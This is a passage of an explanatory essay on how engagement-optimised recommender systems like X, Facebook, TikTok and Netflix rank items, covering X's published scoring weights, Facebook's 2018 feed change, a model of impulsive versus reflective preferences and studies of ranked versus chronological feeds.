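# Engagement-optimised recommender systems: what users can know about their suggestions and how far to trust them

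## What a recommender system is and what counts as engagement

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person from a larger collection. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube use recommender systems to choose what each user sees, and Netflix, Spotify and Amazon use them to suggest films, songs and products. The big social platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, which is how likely the user is to watch, like, comment on or share each one. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray note in *How Platform Recommenders Work* that people have blamed Facebook's algorithms for radicalising users and TikTok's for inundating teenagers with videos about eating disorders. Whether such accusations are right depends on how these systems work and on what a user can fairly conclude from being shown an item.

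Suppose a woman opens Instagram on the bus to work and the first item is a video about sourdough from a baker she has never heard of. No friend sent it to her. Nobody at Instagram tasted the bread, and probably nobody there watched the video. She can infer that the software ranked it near the top of a large stock of possible items for her, mostly because people whose past behaviour resembles hers had reacted to similar videos. Its position therefore reflects her and people like her at least as much as it reflects the baker, and she can't judge from it whether the recipe works.

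The list she scrolls through is her feed. It is personalised, meaning the selection depends on who is looking, so the man in the next seat gets a different list when he opens the same app. Personalisation relies on a profile, the record the platform keeps of what she has watched, skipped, liked and followed, along with whatever the software infers from it. Profiles grow quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, on videos averaging 20 seconds, and skips half of them, leaves a record covering more than half a million videos.

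Engagement is the recorded behaviour itself. Some of it is deliberate, like pressing a button or writing a comment. Some of it she may not notice giving, like dwell time, the seconds she spends looking at an item before scrolling on. A feed is engagement-optimised when the platform ranks it mainly by predicted engagement, or tunes the ranking to raise engagement or time spent. The usual thing to compare it with is a chronological feed, which holds posts from followed accounts only, newest first. (In everyday use the name often covers posts that those accounts have reshared as well.)

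### Why a feed has to leave things out

Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure the Knight First Amendment Institute cites to show why order matters even when people choose whom to follow. Users would have missed some posts in any order. A chronological feed puts the newest posts first. The woman on the bus would see whatever her accounts had posted shortly before she got on, and a shop that posts twenty times a day would have twenty times as many chances to reach her as her sister, who posts once.

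A film catalogue raises the same difficulty, even without a constant supply of new posts. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) reported in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a typical member loses interest after perhaps 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. Some rule has to pick those titles, so anyone who objects to ranking by engagement needs to propose a different rule.

### Recommendation and its neighbours

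A platform has far more freedom over what to put in a feed than in search results, because the user's words limit what a search can return. A failed search can also lead to recommendations. Netflix members often look for films that Netflix does not carry, and the screen then fills with other titles they might like. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt gave the example of somebody typing "usual", presumably for *The Usual Suspects*, which was not available. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, does not separate search from recommendation here. Its definition of a recommender system, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, covers software that prioritises information "including as a result of a search".

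An advertisement is in the feed because somebody paid for it, and a separate recommender system usually chooses it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, auctions places in each user's feed and charges less for an ad that is more engaging and more relevant to that user. An ad for flour that reaches the woman on the bus is therefore a borderline case, because somebody paid for it but a prediction about her also helped put it there.

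Content moderation deals with whether a post breaks the law or the platform's rules, and removal normally applies to every user at once. Demotion sits between moderation and ranking. The platform leaves a doubtful post up but shows it lower down, where fewer people see it. A modest demotion can greatly reduce a post's reach. In a simulation published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cutting users' chance of seeing a post by 10% barely changed how far it spread, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold, because people who didn't see the post couldn't reshare it. The exact figures are specific to the simulation, but they help explain why users find it so hard to tell when their posts have been demoted, since a post's reach varies a lot anyway.

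A newspaper editor judges each story and gives every reader the same front page, whereas no one at Facebook judges each post that way. In 2010, Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster, a weight for the type of item, and the item's age. Engineers set the weights by hand, for example giving photos more weight than text because they expected photos to draw more engagement. This was a kind of editing, but it applied to types of item rather than individual posts.

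### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

EdgeRank came early in the social platforms' shift to ranking. Amazon had begun recommending products in the late 1990s and Netflix had begun recommending films in 2000, but social platforms at first mostly showed users what their chosen accounts posted. Resharing then let posts spread well beyond their authors' own followers. Facebook soon replaced its hand-set weights with machine learning, and Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. That same year, the Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok, whose main feed depends little on whom users follow. It selects from all the platform's videos based on what each user has watched before.

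Meta responded with Reels, short videos from accounts that the user does not follow, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, Americans were spending only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. These figures come from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the US government's claim that Meta held a monopoly in social networking among friends. Meta supplied the figures and had a strong incentive to stress them, since its defence was that it competes with TikTok and YouTube, but the judge accepted them after a trial of more than six weeks. The case is now before an appeals court, where Meta has again pointed to how few posts in its feeds come from friends, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC's monopoly case fails*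 (2026).

Besides TikTok, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed to faster mobile data, better recommendation software and users' outdated friend lists, full of people they had lost touch with, as causes. People had also moved their own sharing into private messages. One internal Instagram document included a complaint that the company was "running out of" posts from friends and family to show.

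When feeds held only posts from followed accounts, a user knew at least that she had chosen the source of every post. Since the change, she cannot assume this about the baker's video.

### Three things called engagement

Companies and researchers use "engagement" to mean a single action, time spent, or returning to the platform over months. One of these can rise while another falls.

Single actions are likes, clicks, comments and shares. Platforms rank posts by them because this feedback arrives immediately and for every post, while nobody has a good way to measure how one post affects whether a user is still on the platform a year later. Actions are also rare. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. So a place near the top of a feed means that a post is more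 likely than others to get a reaction, though not necessarily likely to get one.

A video can get many clicks but little viewing time. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous. Such thumbnails attract clicks, but viewers may leave ten seconds later. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time, which gives almost no credit to videos that people leave so quickly. Companies also like to report time spent to investors. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, quotes Meta's finance chief as saying that ranking changes in the third quarter of 2026 raised the time people spent on Instagram Reels by over 4%.

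Returning over months, which companies call retention, is the hardest of the three to work with. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention their "north star" but say it is not easy to optimise directly. Instead they train the system on a stand-in built from quicker signals, such as whether a member played a show, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. Models that predict this stand-in better often produce flat or even negative results on measures of longer-term satisfaction when Netflix tests them on members. This evidence is useful because the engineers are describing a failure of their own method. An increase in these quick signals does not guarantee better retention, and neither necessarily shows what a person wants.

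### Why advertising rewards engagement

Meta charges most of its users nothing. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $64.60 billion, of which $63.06 billion, or nearly 98%, came from advertising, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That advertising revenue works out to about $17 for the quarter, or 19 cents a day, for each of the 3.64 billion people who use its apps on an average day.

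Those 19 cents depend on how much each person scrolls. Suppose one item in five is an ad. A user who scrolls past 100 items sees 20 ads, and if better ranking keeps her going for another ten items, she sees two more. If she comes back in the evening, she sees more ads. Single actions earn Meta money less directly, by filling out the profile that helps it match ads to people.

Ads also make people use a platform less, so the most profitable feed is not simply the most engaging one. Facebook withholds ads from a small group of users, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that they spend 7% more time on the platform. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described the share of ads as a "tax" when speaking to his board. Meta sets that share separately for each user, partly by tracking how much ads reduce their use of the app. Yet when European regulators made Meta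 offer ad-free versions at €5.99 or €7.99 a month, fewer than 0.01% of users took the offer.

A subscription service such as Netflix earns most of its money from members' fees. Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026) reports that Netflix expects about $2.7 billion from advertising in 2026, roughly 5% of its revenue of about $51.1 billion. A member who watches two hours a month pays the same fee as one on the same plan who watches sixty, but Netflix loses that fee when a member cancels. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked there, credited years of work on recommendations with lowering the monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points. When Netflix tested a new algorithm, it still counted hours, looking at medium-term engagement as well as retention. Netflix also gains from extra use, but an extra evening of viewing is worth less to it than an extra evening of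 scrolling is to Meta.

### How to read the studies

Suppose people who use a chronological feed are calmer about politics than people who use a ranked one. The feed may have calmed them, or calm people may prefer that kind of feed. Randomly assigning people to feeds removes the second explanation. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, so the feed caused any consistent difference that appears later. Companies routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests, on their own products.

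In an audit, researchers outside the company set up scripted accounts, or ask volunteers for copies of their feeds, and record which items appear. This can show that a system serves more of one kind of post than another, but not how the posts affect anyone's opinions. Scripted accounts also don't scroll the way people do, so the items they receive may differ from what real users see.

Results are often given in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Hutchinson reports that almost 45% of the Reels Instagram recommended in the third quarter of 2026 were less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points from the previous quarter. The share had therefore been about 34%, and it rose by about a third. "A third" sounds much bigger than "11 points", though both describe the same change.

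Attitudes have no natural unit, so researchers express effects on them in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly the typical distance between a person and the group's average. For adult men's height, it is about 7 centimetres. An effect of 0.1 SD is like giving every man in one group insoles 7 millimetres thick, a difference that would be hard to see. If you picked one man at random from each group, the one with insoles would be taller about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

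Small effects can matter in a large population. If a trait follows a bell curve and everyone moves up by 0.1 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%. Among a billion users, that is about six million more people.

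## How a platform ranks items by predicted behaviour

A platform has too many posts to evaluate them all each time somebody opens the app, so its software narrows them down in stages. It gathers candidates, filters out the unsuitable ones, predicts how the user would react to each of the rest, and combines those predictions into one ranking score. Then it adjusts the order for variety, safety and advertising. These stages are easiest to follow on X, formerly Twitter, because it has published so much of its code. Twitter released part of its ranking code in March 2023. On 10 January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the code of a new system within seven days, and X released it later that month, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. X added more in May and August. Outsiders can't confirm that X runs exactly this code, but it is detailed enough to trace a post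 through the whole process.

### From millions of posts to a few dozen

Suppose the woman on the bus closes Instagram and opens X. In the notes to its code, X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates. One holds recent posts from the accounts she follows. The other searches millions of posts by everybody else, so it uses a shortcut. One neural network turns her history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Training sets the numbers, without engineers deciding what each one stands for, so that posts she is likely to react to produce high totals. Those posts become candidates. The small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers per list.

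Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, her own posts and posts she has already seen. They also remove posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing a word she has muted.

The remaining posts go to a larger model that X adapted from Grok, xAI's language model. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. It uses her recent actions to estimate the probability that she will like each post, reply to it, repost it, open the author's profile, and so on. X's notes from May list 15 such predictions, including whether she will mute or block the author or report the post. The code has more. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August release, counts about sixty, including how many seconds she will spend looking at the post. None of these predictions is about whether the post is true or well made.

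The transformer scores each candidate separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the pool. X can therefore store scores and reuse them. According to JOPR, X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so someone who refreshes the feed straight away often sees much the same posts. The ranking selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates, and 35 of them reach the screen. The other 15 are spares in case the last safety checks remove something.

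### The scoring formula

To put the candidates in order, the software needs a single number for each. It multiplies the probability of each action by a weight, which is the company's setting for how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Twitter published its weights in 2023, the first major social platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. The highest positive weight, 75, was for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, a figure Social Media Today took from the company's documentation.

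Suppose a friend has posted a photo of her new puppy, and a stranger has posted that cities should ban bicycles. The model predicts that if a thousand people similar to the woman on the bus saw the puppy photo, it would get 100 likes and 5 replies. For the bicycle post, it predicts 20 likes and 40 replies.

| Action | Weight | Puppy: probability | Puppy: weight × probability | Bicycles: probability | Bicycles: weight × probability |
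|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.005 | 0.0675 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| **Score** | | | **0.19** | | **0.93** |

The bicycle post easily ranks higher with a fifth of the likes. This result doesn't depend on the exact weight of a reply. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* noted that a reply was worth 27 reposts in the version Twitter published first. Twitter soon halved that. With a weight of 27, the bicycle post wins by more. With a weight of zero, it still wins by 0.39 to 0.13, because people who argue with strangers often get an answer, and answers are weighted separately.

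The formula had one term for replies, so "what a lovely dog" and "you should be ashamed of yourself" counted the same. Twitter could have predicted hostile replies separately and given them a negative weight. It did predict some negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested", and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that this had a high weight. But many people who dislike a post reply to it without pressing that button.

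Scores only determine the order of posts, so a score of 0.93 does not mean that five times as many people will see the bicycle post. Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned against reading this as two to four times the reach, since reach depends on how users respond and how the software responds to them.

### Why a report has a weight of −234

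X's weights from August 2026 caused a similar misunderstanding. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, has the fullest list. A like was still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5, the same as quoting a post or sending it in a private message. Following the author was worth 4. Copying the post's link had the highest weight of the familiar actions, at 20. Blocking the author counted −31.2, "not interested" −43.2, muting −58.8 and reporting the post −234.

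The weight on a report is 468 times the size of the weight on a like (234 against 0.5), so people began to say that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the day after the release to correct them. The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who have done so. Antipov relays X's explanation that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would subtract about 0.47 for every 1 that the like term adds. The large weight therefore lets a rare action have a moderate effect, and rarity also partly explains the high weight on replies.

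A tiny weight can still matter a lot if the behaviour is common. Twitter's 2023 formula had no term for time spent looking at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute approved of this, because people can't help staring at trashy posts that they would never share. X's newer system does predict viewing time, and according to JOPR gives it a weight of 0.004 per second. If the prediction enters the sum in plain seconds, ten seconds add 0.04, nearly as much as the puppy photo earns from its 10% chance of a like. X may go further in this direction. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said in October that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading.

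X says that in the new system it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that engineers no longer write rules about what makes a post relevant. The transformer learns this from past behaviour. Engineers still choose the weights and most of the steps after the sum by hand.

### Adjusting the order

X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same for replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. A later step moves near-identical posts apart. In the August code, X could also raise one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about 15th or 16th place.

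Safety checks come next, and they differ according to whether the user follows the author. JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only to posts from authors the user doesn't follow. Some of these use spam detectors that X has set to catch as much spam as possible, even though they also catch posts that aren't spam. A post can therefore disappear from non-followers' feeds while followers still see it, and the author may notice only that new readers have stopped coming.

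The last step in ordering the posts is placing the ads, which can move ordinary posts up or down. The software identifies the ranked posts that advertisers would object to appearing beside, and places the ads among the others. A box suggesting accounts to follow goes in sixth place regardless of the scores.

The puppy and the bicycles show how much these adjustments can do. X's August code gives replies a weight of 20 instead of 5 when the post is an original one and its author and the viewer follow each other. If the woman and her friend do, the puppy photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 20 = 0.150. The bicycle post, from a stranger, scores (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5) × 0.75 = 0.158. It still wins, but only just. (This leaves out every other action, and Antipov's list has no separate weight for replies that the author answers.)

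By early December, X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release with the AI model Claude. If the other numbers stayed the same, the puppy photo now scores 0.171 and the bicycle post 0.161, so their order flips even though the posts and the woman haven't changed.

### Ranking without the stages

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, replaced the separate stages with one model for about a quarter of its requests. The model takes in a user's history and generates the videos to show, much as a chatbot generates words. To train it, the engineers still needed a score for how good each choice was. Another network produced that score by combining predictions of watching, liking, commenting and similar actions, and it learned how to combine them for each user.

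So a platform can select items by predicted behaviour without the pipeline and largely without fixed weights. The engineers also judged the result by behaviour, reporting that time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and by 1.24% in a lighter version.

### How a company picks the weights

Companies find their weights mostly by trial, because nobody can work out from first principles that a reply is worth ten likes. Suppose engineers at X suspect that replies count for too much. They could give 1% of users a feed with a reply weight of 4, keep another 1% at 5, and compare the two groups after a few weeks. Perhaps the first group spends slightly less time on X, mutes fewer accounts and opens the app on just as many days. The engineers would then know what the change does, but someone would still have to decide whether the drop in muting justifies the drop in time spent.

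A company that always decides such cases by time spent will gradually adopt weights that raise time spent, even if nobody planned it. Relying on short-term measures can also lead the company to misjudge its own interests, as Netflix's engineers found.

Weights change often, which is why Twitter kept its 2023 weights outside the main code. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already revised the published file once within the first weeks. Mick has tracked X's weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes increased the weight's size by exactly 10%, and the last by almost exactly 5%. These round percentages suggest that someone is adjusting the weight by trial and error rather than deriving it from a theory of how much users mind an unwanted post.

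Most A/B tests also can't show how authors will respond to new weights. The tests compare viewers, and only a few of them, such as 1%, get the new weights, so authors hardly notice. Once the company gives the weights to everyone, authors see which of their posts now do well and start writing more like them.

### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but said the time they did spend there would be better spent. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on leaked documents, reports that the company also made the change because its staff were worried that users were commenting and posting less.

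The new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. Interactions between people who were close to each other counted for more. In theory, this favours the puppy photo, since friends comment on each other's photos.

People also write comments when they are furious. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook's own researchers found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. Parties in several European countries complained to the company about this, and one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The party was describing its own conduct to a company it wanted something from, and politics in those years had other reasons to become more negative. Still, the party had no obvious reason to invent a story that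 made it look worse.

The angry-face reaction gives firmer evidence because Facebook later changed only that weight. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reported that an angry face had counted five times as much as a like since 2017. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users got less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on the site stayed the same.

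Zuckerberg had asked for meaningful interactions. Facebook's software could count comments, and its weights scored a long comment as meaningful regardless of who wrote it or what mood they were in.

### Learning from its own choices

The model behind a feed learns from how users reacted to posts that earlier versions of the feed showed them. If X has never shown the woman a post about beekeeping, it has no direct record of how she reacts to one. This is one reason to raise a little-seen post to around 16th place now and then, because the reactions to it provide new information. Without some exploration, a feed can narrow to the kinds of posts that the model's early predictions favoured, which is one of the mechanisms people mean by "filter bubbles".

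A reply can start a feedback loop. Suppose the woman replies to the stranger's post and criticises his views on bicycles. The platform records her reply, and the model raises its estimate of the probability that she will reply to the next such post from 0.04 to 0.06. With the 2023 weights, this increase adds 0.27 to that post's score, more than the puppy photo's entire score. She then sees more posts like it, and some of them annoy her into replying again.

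404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein of Stanford University and colleagues recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, asked them about their values, and recorded their feeds through a browser extension. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their stated values, while the posts that X's ranking amplified tended to go against them. Most likes and reposts went to posts that matched. The mismatch appeared in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the ranking seemed to learn more from them than from the rest.

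The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. The effect was stronger among Democrats, which Epstein acknowledged could be because X carries more right-wing posts or because Democrats are quicker to argue with posts they dislike.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, later more or less confirmed the mechanism. He wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to ragebait, posts written to make people angry enough to respond. In July 2026 X gave that prediction what he called a 15x boost for friends' posts, and he said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. The change in the published code is smaller. JOPR found that X adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, making it 20, or four times as much. Bier gave no figures to support the fall in ragebait. His claim about the cause of ragebait is more credible than his claim about the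 effect of the change, because he was admitting a fault in a product he had run.

### Signals other than engagement

Companies also use signals that don't come from engagement, mainly surveys and quality classifiers. Hardly anybody answers surveys, so platforms predict the missing answers. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked some viewers of Facebook Reels how well a video matched their interests, then trained a small model on the answers to estimate what people would have said about all the other videos. The estimate is added to the ranking sum alongside the predictions of watching and liking, with a weight that Meta's engineers again choose by testing. X also sometimes places a survey in the feed, in 12th position.

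A quality classifier is a model that sorts posts by what they contain, such as spam, gore or AI-written filler. According to Mick, X has recently begun using classifiers to label posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks, which its ranking formula would otherwise reward. X describes the label for replies as excluding predicted replies when it ranks the post. If the label works, a post that adds "agree or disagree?" to a photo gains no points for the replies it is predicted to get. Mick could not confirm that X has switched this on, because one setting is missing from the public code.

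These classifiers can demote a post that baits people into replying or keep spam out of strangers' feeds, but they mostly don't raise a post's score. Predicted behaviour still determines the order of the posts that pass, so the baker's sourdough video gets no extra points for having a recipe that works.

### When a system is engagement-optimised

Nearly every large platform now mixes several kinds of signal, so using a survey or a safety filter doesn't show whether a feed is engagement-optimised. Under a stricter test, a system is engagement-optimised if it ranks items for engagement or if the company tunes the ranking for engagement.

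To test how a platform ranks posts, a researcher can take the posts that survive filtering for a large sample of users and record the 35 that each user actually receives. The researcher then ranks the same posts in two ways. The first uses only predictions of behaviour, including mutes and reports, since those are behaviour too. The second uses only everything else, such as predicted survey answers, quality labels, freshness and whether the user follows the author. If the ranking based on behaviour reproduces more of the 35 posts users actually received, the platform ranks mainly by predicted engagement.

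A company's A/B tests can show whether it tunes its system for engagement. The relevant tests are those in which engagement or time spent moved one way and other measures, such as survey ratings, moved the other. If the company usually adopted the version with more engagement, it tunes the system for engagement. Tests in which every measure improved don't count, because any company would have adopted those changes.

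X would almost certainly meet the condition on ranking, since the published weights all apply to predicted behaviour and the rest of the ranking system is mostly discounts and filters. Facebook's 2018 feed would too, even though Zuckerberg expected it to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. A chronological feed would not, because it doesn't use predictions. Running the test properly requires the predictions for real users and the records of past experiments, which only the companies have.

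## Whether engagement shows what users want

Ranking by predicted engagement would do little harm if people engaged only with what they wanted to see. Economists often infer what people want from what they buy. Someone who takes the apple when the pear costs the same presumably prefers apples. Whether watching a video to the end similarly shows that someone wanted to see it depends partly on what "want" means.

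### What a person does, says and would want

A person's revealed preference is what others infer she wants from her behaviour. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. Her reflective preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought it over without hurrying. Her behaviour and survey answers may not show her reflective preference, and she may not have worked it out herself.

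Suppose the woman on the bus has had headaches for a week, and Instagram shows her a video in which a man lists the early signs of a brain tumour. The video frightens her, and she watches all 90 seconds. She would have watched a video she loved for just as long, so her revealed preference is for more videos like this one. If Instagram asked her that evening, she would probably say she never wants to see another. But we can't infer from her fear what she would want on reflection, because a video about a gas leak in her street might have frightened her just as much, and she would have been glad to see it.

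Her angry reply to the stranger's post about bicycles is harder to judge. She may think on reflection that somebody ought to answer him, and be pleased that she did, without wanting ten more such posts tomorrow. A ranking system has to treat her reaction to one post as evidence about others, so it can misjudge what she wants to see even when her reply was sincere.

She saved a documentary about the Aral Sea in March and has never opened it. She would say she wants to watch it, but every evening since, she has picked something else. (A platform may count the save as engagement, in which case her behaviour gives conflicting evidence about what she wants.) She may be too tired at ten at night for a film she would value more than what she does watch. Or she may just like the idea of being someone who watches such documentaries, and would delete it if she were honest with herself. In that case,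 her behaviour is a better guide to her reflective preference than her words are.

The idea of a reflective preference is easy to abuse, since anyone who disapproves of a kind of video can claim that people don't really want it. Such a claim needs evidence, such as users' regret or their efforts to stop themselves. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) say that users who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often those with the highest engagement. They give no figures for this, but they cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier.

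### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl. If the guest had finished the salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

Their model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self, which they call system 1, reacts only to the item in front of it. The reflective self, system 2, looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the person's actual ones. The user goes through items one at a time, and four quantities describe what happens:

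- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes, such as reading or sleeping.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without deciding to. The paper calls this "moreishness".

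A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, she gains *v* − *W* from each item on average, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W*. Adding up the phases gives

value of a session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

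length of a session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose the woman watches baking videos, with *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5. She wants 10 videos and watches 11. The company tries two changes. The first favours videos that cut off just before the cake comes out of the oven, which raises *p* to 0.8. The second gives her more varied recipes, which keep her interested for longer and raise *q* to 0.923.

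| | At the start | More cliffhangers | More varied recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos she wants | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Videos she watches after that | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Length of session** | **11** | **14** | **14** |
| Gain from the videos she wants | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Cost of the others | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Value of session** | **4** | **1** | **5.5** |

Both changes lengthen her sessions from 11 videos to 14. The cliffhangers reduce the value of a session by three quarters, while the recipes increase it by more than a third. A company that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart.

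If the company keeps adding cliffhangers, sessions get longer until *p* reaches 5/6. She then watches 15 videos and gets nothing out of it on balance. If *p* rises any further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, engagement is always highest where the user's net gain is zero. On the company's charts, engagement would climb steadily and then collapse without warning.

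Moreish videos can also be better ones, because people enjoy suspense. Suppose *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p* and *q* stays at 0.9. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, the session grows from 10 videos to 11 and its value rises from 5 to 6. By *p* = 0.8 the session has 14 videos but its value has fallen to 4.2, and it reaches zero when *p* is about 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only until value peaks, and session length doesn't show where that happens.

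The model assumes that the company wants its users to be happy and has no interest in advertising money. The company still misreads what users want because it infers this from their behaviour, so dropping ads would not fix the problem. A charity that built a browser plug-in to re-rank feeds by users' past activity would make the same mistake.

The paper doesn't measure *p* for any real platform, so it doesn't show how much of this happens in practice. It also counts only what the reflective self values. Someone who values a few minutes of mindless fun for their own sake will think the paper overstates how bad the four extra videos are. But that person would have to say the same about the chips eaten by the guest who wishes the host would take them away.

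### Tweets people react to and tweets they say they want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 about tweets from their own feeds. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

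The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets alone. For comparison, a difference of 0.47 SD in men's heights is more than 3 centimetres. The ranked tweets also contained more hostility towards people on the other political side (out-group animosity), by 0.24 SD. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD).

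Participants' answers suggest that they didn't want all this, at least in politics. They said they wanted the political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked less than the political tweets in the chronological set, by 0.18 SD. Across all tweets, they said they wanted the ranked ones slightly more, by 0.06 SD.

Users' behaviour gives a different impression. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the ranked timeline than on the chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on the same platform later in 2023, which likewise found that moving users from a chronological feed to the ranked one raised their engagement.

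Milli and colleagues had each participant judge about twenty tweets in a row, whereas people using Twitter scroll past most of what they see. Their participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a 2020 national survey). X has since replaced the ranking system they studied. Still, they compared two sets of tweets for the same people, so the participants' age and politics can't explain why the two sets differed.

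### Posts that match a person's values

Answers about single tweets depend on which tweets happen to be in the feed that day. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead asked people about their values in general. Their participants were the 715 X users whose replies seemed to be a misleading signal for X's ranking.

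They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, security and concern for nature. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then measured which values made X more likely to promote a post into the ranked For You feed, using only posts from accounts each person followed.

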